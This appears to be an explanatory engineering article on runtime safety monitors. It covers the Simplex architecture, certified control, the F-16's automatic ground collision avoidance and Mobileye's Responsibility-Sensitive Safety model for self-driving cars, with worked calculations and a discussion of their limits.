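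Foo uses list sorting to explain the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name. Suppose programmers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They can run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort only has to confirm the order, which takes little time. If quicksort left items out of order, bubble sort corrects the order, and the only loss is speed.

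Sorting correctly is the critical requirement here, and speed is only desirable. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity* makes the same distinction for power steering. Drivers must still be able to steer when the power fails, so the car needs a mechanical backup, but they can manage if steering is harder. Foo's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

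### The recoverable set of an inverted pendulum

Sha's group demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart keeps upright by driving back and forth. Foo describes an online laboratory where people could upload control software for a real pendulum, including software with deliberate bugs, and watch the fallback take over before the rod fell.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the numbers for such a pendulum. Its state is $x = (p, v, \theta, \omega)$: the cart's position and speed, the rod's angle from the vertical and its angular speed. The control input is the motor voltage $V$. Near the upright position the system approximately follows

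$$\begin{aligned} \dot{p} &= v, \\ \dot{\theta} &= \omega, \\ \dot{v} &= 1.94V - 10.95v - 2.75\theta + 0.0043\omega, \\ \dot{\omega} &= 28.58\theta + 24.92v - 0.044\omega - 4.44V. \end{aligned}$$

A dot marks a rate of change. Engineers write the four equations together as $\dot{x} = Ax + BV$, where the matrix $A$ holds the coefficients of the state and the vector $B$ holds the coefficients of the voltage. The term $28.58\theta$ makes the rod's angular acceleration grow with its angle, so a leaning rod falls faster and faster. The safe set contains the states in which the cart is within 1 metre of the centre, moves no faster than 1 m/s and keeps the rod within 15° of the vertical. The motor accepts at most 4.95 volts in either direction.

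The fallback multiplies each part of the state by a constant and adds the results:

$$V = Kx, \quad K = (0.4072,\ 7.2373,\ 18.6269,\ 3.6725).$$

It would be no use switching to this fallback when the rod reaches 15°, because by then the rod may be falling too fast for the motor to catch it. To find out when the switch has to happen, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*. This is a measure, somewhat like energy, that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the fallback is in control. For a linear system they usually choose $L(x) = x^T P x$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix of constants. Under the fallback, $L$ changes at the rate

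$$\dot{L} = x^T\left[(A+BK)^T P + P(A+BK)\right]x.$$

If the matrix in square brackets has no positive eigenvalue, $L$ cannot rise, and a state with $L \le 1$ keeps $L \le 1$ for ever. The states with $L \le 1$ form a four-dimensional ellipsoid. If the whole ellipsoid lies inside the safe set, and the fallback never asks for more than 4.95 volts anywhere in it, then the ellipsoid is a control-invariant set and the fallback can safely take over at any point inside. Engineers write these conditions as *linear matrix inequalities*, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently, and search for the largest ellipsoid that meets them. For this pendulum the result, multiplied out and rounded, is

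$$\begin{aligned} L(x) ={}& 33.93\,\theta^2 + 2.21\,v^2 + 1.05\,p^2 + 0.84\,\omega^2 \\ &+ 9.33\,v\theta + 8.05\,\theta\omega + 2.42\,p\theta + 2.02\,v\omega + 0.52\,pv + 0.40\,p\omega. \end{aligned}$$

If the cart is at rest in the centre and the rod is momentarily still, only the $\theta^2$ term remains. The rod is then recoverable if $33.93\,\theta^2 \le 1$, so for angles up to 0.172 radians, or 9.8°. A motionless rod at 12° breaks no constraint, but this fallback is not guaranteed to recover it.

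The rod's speed matters as much as its angle. At 5° with the cart at rest in the centre, the rod is inside the ellipsoid if it is falling outwards at up to 35° per second or swinging back at up to 83° per second. The ellipsoid reaches 15° only where the rod is already swinging back at about 74° per second. The ellipsoid also just touches the limits on the cart's position and speed and on the voltage, so a stronger motor could make the recoverable set larger, much as better brakes do for a car.

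The decision logic has to look one time step ahead, because a bad command could carry the state out of the ellipsoid before the next check. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this. The software can simulate the step, compute every state reachable within it, or switch early, at the edge of a smaller region from which no single step can take the system out of the ellipsoid.

### Sha's case against three versions

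Since voting protects a plant against a faulty pressure sensor, engineers might hope to protect a machine in the same way, by writing its controller three times and letting the versions vote. Sha argued that this usually makes matters worse, because the three teams have to share one budget. He modelled the probability that software works throughout a mission of length $t$ as

$$R = e^{-kCt/E},$$

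where $C$ is the software's complexity, $E$ is the effort spent on developing it and $k$ is a constant. Complexity here means how many cases somebody must check to be sure the software is correct. More complexity lowers reliability. More effort raises it, but with diminishing returns at high reliability, since the last few bugs are the hardest to find.

Take $k = t = 1$, a controller of complexity 10 and a total budget of 10.

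| Design | Effort per version | Probability of working |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 10 | 0.37 |
| Three complex versions, of which two must be right | 3.33 | 0.007 |
| Three complex versions tried in turn, with a perfect test of each result | 3.33 | 0.14 |
| A core of complexity 1 | 5 | 0.82 |

Each of the three voting versions works with probability $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so two are seldom right at the same time. Even this calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which Foo notes nobody can ensure. Voting beats spending the whole budget on a single version only if that version would already be at least about 96% reliable.

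0.82 is the probability that the critical functions keep working. It doesn't measure performance, since the other half of the budget goes to a complex controller that is right only 14% of the time. The decision logic also has to work, so its complexity adds to the core's. If it doubles the core's complexity to 2, the 0.82 falls to 0.67.

Sha chose the formula because it fits his assumptions about software development, and nothing in the slides suggests that he measured $k$ on real projects, so the exact probabilities matter little. The comparison does show that Simplex helps only if the critical job is much simpler than the whole job. With a core of complexity 5 and half the budget, the probability is 0.37, the same as for one complex controller with the whole budget. It is far from obvious that a car's critical job is simple enough.

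### Handing control back

In early Simplex systems, a nominal controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. In a car, this would leave many trips unfinished. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for returning control to a neural network and a way to retrain the network while the fallback has control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a similar two-way switch for path-tracking vehicles.

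In one test by Phan and colleagues, a simulated rover had to reach a target in a field of obstacles. It had a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braked at 1.6 m/s², so it needed up to 0.2 metres to stop. The researchers wanted it to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they added a centimetre for anything protruding between two sensor beams. At top speed, the fallback took over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, equal to five time steps of travel at top speed, prevented control from switching back and forth.

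In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over 456 times. While the fallback was in control, the software simulated what the network would have done and penalised any command that would have been unrecoverable. After about 71,000 of these updates, the researchers ran the network on its own from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before the retraining, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command only from 100 to 78, probably because such training spends little time near the boundary where the mistakes occur.

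In one pendulum experiment, the software replaced every unrecoverable command during training with the fallback's command, and the network learned only from the replacement. After training, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When it instead learned from its own unrecoverable commands, with a penalty for each, it proposed none. So if a safety filter corrects a learned controller's commands without also penalizing them during training, the controller may never learn to do without the filter.

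Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The fallback turns off the pump, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered. To decide whether a state is recoverable, the software therefore simulates the patient with the pump off until blood sugar starts to rise, and checks that it never falls below 4 mmol/L. In all these experiments, the controllers had the full state of the system, which a car's sensors cannot provide.

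Even with a good rule for returning control, a fallback may intervene too often, because verification tools usually underestimate the recoverable set to be safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the set during operation. When the nominal controller proposes a command that would lead to a state outside the known set, the fallback takes over, and the software then checks whether the fallback would have worked from that state. If so, it adds the state to the set. If not, it searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set and adds that sequence to the fallback.

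Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the two controllers can interfere with each other so that the machine makes no progress. For example, the nominal controller might keep heading for a narrow gap while the fallback keeps braking in front of it. A larger recoverable set does not necessarily solve this problem. In response, the team, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tried to verify neural controllers directly. They succeeded with a network that avoids aircraft collisions, but they consider direct verification too difficult for neural networks in general.

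### Checking an unverified fallback

Maderbacher and colleagues also point out that much of the research on Simplex assumes a verified fallback. Engineers can compute one for a linear system, such as the pendulum near its upright position, but there is no direct method for most nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for advance verification by checking each fallback plan as it arises. Two other methods, backup barrier functions and gatekeeper, also evaluate a fallback during operation.

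Black-Box Simplex follows the same inductive cycle as a car's safety filter, using a stored plan whenever a new one fails its check. An unverified planner produces each plan by extending the nominal controller's proposed command into a sequence that should end in a permanently safe state. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both the nominal controller and the planner are wrong, provided that the checker is correct, the model is accurate and the system starts with a safe sequence.

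The tests used simulated F-16 fighters that start on a circle and fly towards one another across it. An aircraft cannot end its plan by stopping in mid-air, so the initial safe sequence was to fly in clockwise circles for ever. Later sequences had to end with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving steadily apart. The planner used neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft.

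With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other, far less than the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the checker and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which had not been programmed. The checker also reduced unnecessary detours. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and so stay closer to their straight courses.

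These results depend on one checker having every aircraft's plans and a model that predicts their motion exactly. In a separate simulation of seven small robots, Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors and disturbances, and computing the reachable sets took only about 2 milliseconds. But the robots were still cooperating, and a car's checker does not have the plans of the drivers around it.

### Two small vehicles

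The Johns Hopkins laboratory had already built a verified fallback for aircraft collision avoidance, and was using the same approach in a watchdog that keeps experimental aircraft inside their test range. In 2023, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues adapted the method to a one-fifth-scale car in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*. The car's nominal controller combined smoothness, progress towards the goal and distance from obstacles into a single score. It could therefore accept a smaller safety margin for a faster or smoother drive, and sensor noise might then be enough to cause a collision. The fallback intervened only in critical states, where just a few of the possible actions would still let the car avoid a later collision.

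The researchers ran simulations and drove the real car among obstacles. They write that the fallback rules out collisions as long as the car and the obstacles move within the bounds it assumes. For the demanding simulations, they make the weaker claim that it significantly reduced the number of collisions.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on two physical machines and addressed the risk that a computer fault could disable both controllers. They divided one chip between two isolated virtual machines. One ran the neural network, and the other ran the fallback, the decision logic and the link to the motors. If the network's output was late, the decision logic could switch to the fallback.

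Nesti and colleagues' first machine was a pendulum on a rotating arm. The decision logic computed $x^T P x$ every 2 milliseconds, switched to the fallback when the value reached 1, and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control and the fallback recovered it. The logic tested only the present state, because predicting the next one would have taken too much computing time. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require that prediction. They relied instead on the ellipsoid $x^T P x < 1$ being much smaller than the true recoverable set, and in their experiments no single step took the pendulum beyond recovery.

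Their second machine was a rover that drove along corridors at up to about 3 m/s. Both the neural network and the fallback used distances measured by LiDAR, a laser sensor. A camera only detected the code that marked the end of the course. As the rover neared an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor. Throwing a cardboard box in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

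The zones at the rover's sides were less cautious than those in front because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many false stops. The researchers justified the smaller zones partly on the grounds that the network could not request more than 1 m/s, but they doubled that limit in their simulated cyberattack. The rover still finished the course without an emergency stop, because the front and side zones slowed it down when it came too close to the walls. However, one successful run is weak evidence that side zones designed for the lower limit are adequate at the higher one.

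### Certified control: who checks the perception?

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that the corridor rover's dilemma is unavoidable for this kind of monitor on a road. Simplex provides a simple substitute for the nominal controller, but both controllers rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. If the perception software fails to detect a lorry, even a verified braking controller will not brake for it. In a car, interpreting sensor data is harder and more prone to error than deciding how to steer and brake.

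Tanya Crenshaw, a student of Sha's, encountered the problem on a laboratory testbed of small cars, some of which were colliding in 2004. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) reports that the software that located the cars by camera was unreliable. Her Simplex version identified the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence in each location, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain. This safeguard doesn't work when the software reports a wrong location with high confidence.

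Nesti and colleagues gave the fallback simpler perception by relying on a few LiDAR distances, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that this can work in general. They want a monitor to be *verifiable*, *tolerant*, meaning that it does not intervene unnecessarily, and *sensitive*, meaning that it prevents the collisions it should. These requirements conflict in snow. A simple monitor might brake if 10% of the LiDAR's points are closer than the stopping distance, but a motorcycle could cover less than 10% of the view and go unnoticed. A lower threshold makes the car brake for snowflakes. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could be both tolerant and sensitive, but would probably be too complex to verify.

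An alternative, *certified control*, requires the nominal controller to send a *certificate* with each command, containing sensor readings that show the command to be safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to include but cannot alter or invent any. The monitor that checks the certificate can be small because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

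For driving straight ahead in snow, the process works as follows:

1. The nominal controller identifies the LiDAR points that it believes are snowflakes and leaves them out of the certificate.
2. The monitor checks that every remaining point is at least a stopping distance away.
3. It checks that the points span the whole cross-section of the lane, with no gap wider or taller than a set limit.
4. If both checks succeed, the car may continue. Otherwise the monitor blocks the command or replaces it with a safer one.

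Each distant point is physical evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If no gap between points is more than, say, 20 centimetres across in either direction, no obstacle larger than that in both directions can go undetected within the stopping distance. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and discards its points, the certificate has a hole and the monitor rejects it.

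The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the confetti and rejected them when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its software libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for certificates of up to 100 points.

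The sensors still have to work. The certificate describes only the size and shape of what may be ahead, so it can't distinguish a paper bag from a similarly shaped rock. A tall, thin pole might fit between the measured points and be missed. The monitor may also stop a car on an empty road if a bug keeps the controller from producing a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede that this becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky. Their approach would be hard to apply to a car driven by a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, because the network produces no certificate for the monitor to check.

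### Automatic ground avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots who lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It works much like Simplex, except that the untrusted nominal controller is a human pilot.

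The fallback rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up. The software starts the fallback when it predicts, from the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map, that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, according to *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much height the manoeuvre needs. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30° and 250 m/s, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes 1.5 seconds to react and roll upright, it drops about 188 metres. It then pulls out of the dive along a circular arc. With a net acceleration of $a = 40$ m/s², about four times gravity, the arc has a radius of

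$$r = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{250^2}{40} \approx 1{,}560 \text{ metres},$$

and the aircraft loses another $r(1 - \cos 30°)$, or 209 metres, before it is level. The recovery therefore has to begin at least 397 metres above flat ground. The same aircraft flying level at 100 metres is in no danger unless the map shows a hill ahead, so a simple minimum altitude would be a poor trigger.

Starting the recovery three seconds earlier would add 375 metres of margin, but fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose. If the system took over during a normal attack run, it would spoil the attack, and the pilot would soon stop trusting it. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, therefore requires that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Like the safety filter in a car, it has to wait until the fallback is about to become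 impossible. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog, whereas in Simplex the decision logic makes the final decision.

Before the system entered service, Air Force and NASA crews flew an F-16 for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The last test flight crossed Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in the same magazine, describes a later case in which a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre and the aircraft rolled itself upright and recovered.

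Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory's earlier *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports a higher total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The official count may be older or leave out the F-22s.

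The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Because they account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, this would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The number of saves cannot confirm the estimate without the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, in each save, an automatic fallback took over from a failing nominal controller in normal service, which is evidence that experiments with small rovers or simulated aircraft do not provide.

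Auto GCAS also avoids much of the perception problem that Jackson and colleagues describe. Because the ground is mapped and does not move, the system does not have to recognise it in a camera image or predict its movement. It does need an accurate map and an accurate position for the aircraft.

Maps do not show other aircraft. Weber reports that the team has developed a companion system, Auto ACAS, to avoid collisions in the air, and has combined it with the ground-avoidance system to form Auto ICAS. The combined system has to choose a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft, which may also be manoeuvring, without flying into the ground.

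## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: which behaviour of others to assume

Other drivers can move into a self-driving car's path, so its designers have to decide which behaviour of others the fallback must handle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed an answer, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), in their 2017 paper for Mobileye.

They started from the *duty of care* in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. People must take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others, but they need not guard against every conceivable act. RSS turns this duty into formulas for five rules:

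1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims for a car that never causes a crash, although others may still crash into it. Its formulas must also let the car drive in normal traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be very careful, but it would hold up everyone behind it.

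### Dangerous situations and proper responses

RSS defines a safe distance for each pair of road users. When they are closer than that, the situation is *dangerous*, and RSS prescribes a *proper response*. A car behind another car may carry on during a short response time, and may accelerate up to a limit. After that it must brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.

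The proper response is therefore a fallback, and the safe distance is the boundary of its recoverable set. The proof is by induction, as for a safety filter. Every dangerous period ends without a collision because the safe distance leaves enough room for the proper response. If all road users respond properly, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

The software can consider a car's neighbours in traffic one at a time. Each neighbour puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest limit. This works because no basic response requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from a tailgater, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the cars together.

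### Deriving the safe following distance

Suppose a rear car drives at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is accelerating.

1. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at $a$. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + \rho a$.
2. It then brakes at $b_{min}$, the least braking that its developer promises, and covers a further $(v_r + \rho a)^2/(2b_{min})$ before it stops.
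3. The front car brakes from the start at $b_{max}$, the hardest braking that the rear car's software allows for, and covers $v_f^2/(2b_{max})$.

The gap at the start must be at least the difference between the two cars' distances, and it can't be negative:

$$d = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right\}.$$

If the front car brakes harder than the rear one, comparing where the cars stop is enough to rule out a collision. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower than the rear one, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

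Suppose a rear car drives at 20 m/s behind a front car at 15 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{max} = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while it responds and 55.1 metres while it brakes. The front car covers 14.1 metres while it brakes, so the safe distance is 51.3 metres. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 40.4 metres, close to the 40 metres given by the two-second rule. If both drive at 30 m/s, it is 79 metres, or a gap of 2.6 seconds.

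The proper response is often much gentler than an emergency stop. If the gap in the first example falls to 51.3 metres while the front car keeps driving at 15 m/s, the rear car has to brake for only about 0.15 seconds after its response time, because braking reduces the safe distance faster than the gap closes.

$b_{max}$ is hard to choose because the rear car can't inspect the front car's brakes. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², a gap of 37.3 metres is enough, so assuming 8 m/s² adds 14 metres unnecessarily. With no limit on $b_{max}$, the required gap rises to 65.4 metres, as if the front car were already standing still. But if the software assumes 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap could be 2.8 metres too short, and the rear car could hit the front car at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameter values, since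 these values determine what every driver may expect of the others.

### Lanes, junctions and hidden road users

The lateral rule works the same way. Two cars are a safe lateral distance apart if they could both steer towards each other for the response time, then both stop moving sideways, and still have a small gap between them. A situation is dangerous only if the lateral and following distances are both too short, and whichever became too short last determines the response. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no following distance, so the situation becomes dangerous only when one drifts too close to the other. The drifting car must then stop moving sideways.

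At junctions, the car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other route. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to do so.

RSS needs further assumptions about hidden road users. If a building hides the crossing road at a junction, a hidden car could always be driving fast enough to arrive too soon, so a driver who assumed the worst would never pull out. RSS lets the software assume a top speed for the hidden car, and that speed depends on the place and on who has priority.

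The software may also assume that the driver in front is responding properly to whatever is hidden ahead of them. If that driver instead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the following car would need a gap of 45 metres to stop from 30 m/s, even with strong braking at 10 m/s² and no response delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject requiring such a gap as impractical because drivers on fast roads commonly keep much less. The following car must still brake or swerve if that would help, but it could crash without having broken a rule.

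### IEEE 2846

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. Developers may use RSS or another model. Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a competitor of Mobileye, then became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022).

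The standard does less than the 2017 paper proposed. IEEE's working group explains that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Developers also have to find suitable values themselves. IEEE (2024) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, which offers methods for choosing these values and validating them against the safety model's output. A standard from the China ITS Industry Alliance follows RSS more closely. It bases its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on the model, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

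### Unknown brakes and slippery roads

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the following-distance rule performs on real roads. Intel paid for the research and employed Weast, but the paper is quite critical of the rule.

It first identifies a gap in the formula. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The rear car would stop well before the point where the front car stops, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But because the rear car responds late, it would hit the front car while both were still moving unless it started at least 1.9 metres behind. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a term that covers it.

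A couple of metres is easy to add, but friction is a bigger problem because braking depends on the tyres, the surface, the slope and any bend in the road. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the front car brakes at 0.7 to 1 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity) and the rear car at 0.6 to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and manages only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the safe distance is 695 metres. The two cars may also have different grip on the same road, for example if the front car's tyres run in cleared tracks and the rear car's tyres run on the ice beside them.

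Assuming the worst case in all conditions would make a car leave a 700-metre gap even in summer, which nobody would accept. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" and "possible ice on a hill". Engineers prove a safe distance for each region, and software selects the region that applies, which it can infer from context. Near freezing, the car would switch to a cautious region before a bridge even if it had not detected ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down in case a child followed.

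This separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. The estimate still matters, because if a car selects "dry road" on ice, its proof is valid but assumes the wrong road conditions. The paper left the mathematics of switching between regions to later work.

The safe choice is to assume good grip for the front car and poor grip for one's own. Underestimating the front car's grip makes the calculated following distance too short, because the front car can stop sooner than expected. This error is especially easy to overlook because assuming a slippery road can seem cautious. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) treats it as the critical error for software that estimates the front car's friction.

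### Pedestrians

The 2017 RSS paper has a section on pedestrians, contrary to the complaint that RSS ignores them. A pedestrian standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they would cover half a metre before stopping again. A car must therefore always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

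For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres with the same parameters, but the formula yields about 5 metres. The larger number looks like an error on the cautious side.

A better objection is that RSS relies on pedestrians behaving reasonably, and some don't. On residential streets, the car must yield to them. But if someone is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, RSS allows the software to assume that they will stay on the pavement. Suppose the car approaches at 50 km/h and the person steps out 15 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits them at about 29 km/h. Under RSS, the car is not responsible. The software may also assume that nobody will jump out from behind a parked car.

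In its later description of the fourth rule, Mobileye gives children near a school as an example of when to take extra care, but doesn't say how much slower the car should drive. Mobileye also argues that some risk has to be accepted, because a car that was ready for a child on a fast electric bike to emerge from behind any parked vehicle would have to crawl along every residential street and block traffic. No human drives like that, and Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable.

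That is a fair point about ordinary streets, and a human driver would also hit some people who step out at the last moment. But a seven-year-old chasing a ball can't be expected to follow the rules, and their behaviour is foreseeable. The proof can't determine what speed is acceptable near a school, because it takes that judgement as an input. The same applies to deer, dogs and new kinds of electric scooter, for which engineers may not even have good bounds on speed and acceleration.

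### Missed objects and blameless crashes

RSS depends on perception as much as other fallbacks do. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that even the first rule offers no guarantee if the software misses the car in front. Mobileye treats perception errors separately from driving decisions. It aims for decisions that never cause a crash and for a very low, measured rate of perception errors.

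To reach that rate, Mobileye uses one perception system based on cameras and another based on radar and LiDAR. If each missed something critical once in about 32,000 hours, independently of the other, both would do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. It is feasible to test each system separately to its required rate, but not to test the combination to one miss in a billion hours. However, the calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, as with the pressure sensors in a chemical plant. If just 1% of one system's misses had a cause that also made the other fail, such as heavy snow, the combined rate would be about 300 times higher.

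Even with perfect perception, a car that avoids blame under RSS can still be involved in a harmful crash. RSS calls a road user responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly. This definition is precise, but it doesn't always match what people mean by causing an accident. If the driver in front swerves and reveals a stationary car, the following car may hit it without anyone in the crash being responsible. If a car slides on spilled oil, the model's assumption about friction has failed, and its rules can't divide the blame between the driver, whoever spilled the oil and whoever should have cleaned it up. The formal version of the fifth rule applies only when some manoeuvre would avoid the collision completely. It doesn't require a car to slow down before an impact it can't prevent, though any sensible developer would make it brake.

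Defenders of RSS reply that no car can prevent every crash, and that we call human drivers safe if they drive responsibly. This is a good answer to anyone who demands absolute safety, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small. A fleet could crash often without ever being to blame, if the people around it often behave in ways that count as unreasonable under RSS. The developer would need crash data to find out, so the proof does not entirely replace the test miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticised. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in rules that assign blame to others, which is one more reason for regulators to set the parameters.

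Mobileye's more recent safety work requires both kinds of evidence. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises a later paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and others. Under that paper's approach, a self-driving car must be statistically no more dangerous than human drivers and must also avoid unreasonable risks. The developer must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks. Matching human drivers is a far lower target than the thousandfold improvement in the 2017 paper.

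### RSS in 2025 and 2026

Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, an electric van designed as a robotaxi, uses a Mobileye driving policy based on RSS, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. The same publication's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports that the two companies were testing about 100 of these vans in Europe and Los Angeles and planned to remove the safety drivers in the United States in the second half of 2026. Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027, according to *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026).

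According to Mobileye (2026), the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review under European rules. The review covered the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities. The recommendation is evidence that Mobileye manages safety systematically, but it does not show that the RSS parameters are right or that the cars rarely crash.

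Researchers now treat RSS as a standard tool and adapt it to other uses. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses RSS's following-distance rule to space aircraft in urban air corridors. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which is useful in a deployed car but less so in a search for difficult tests. It therefore replaces them with distances closer to the physical limits, to generate scenarios in which a crash is avoidable but the software under test fails to avoid it.

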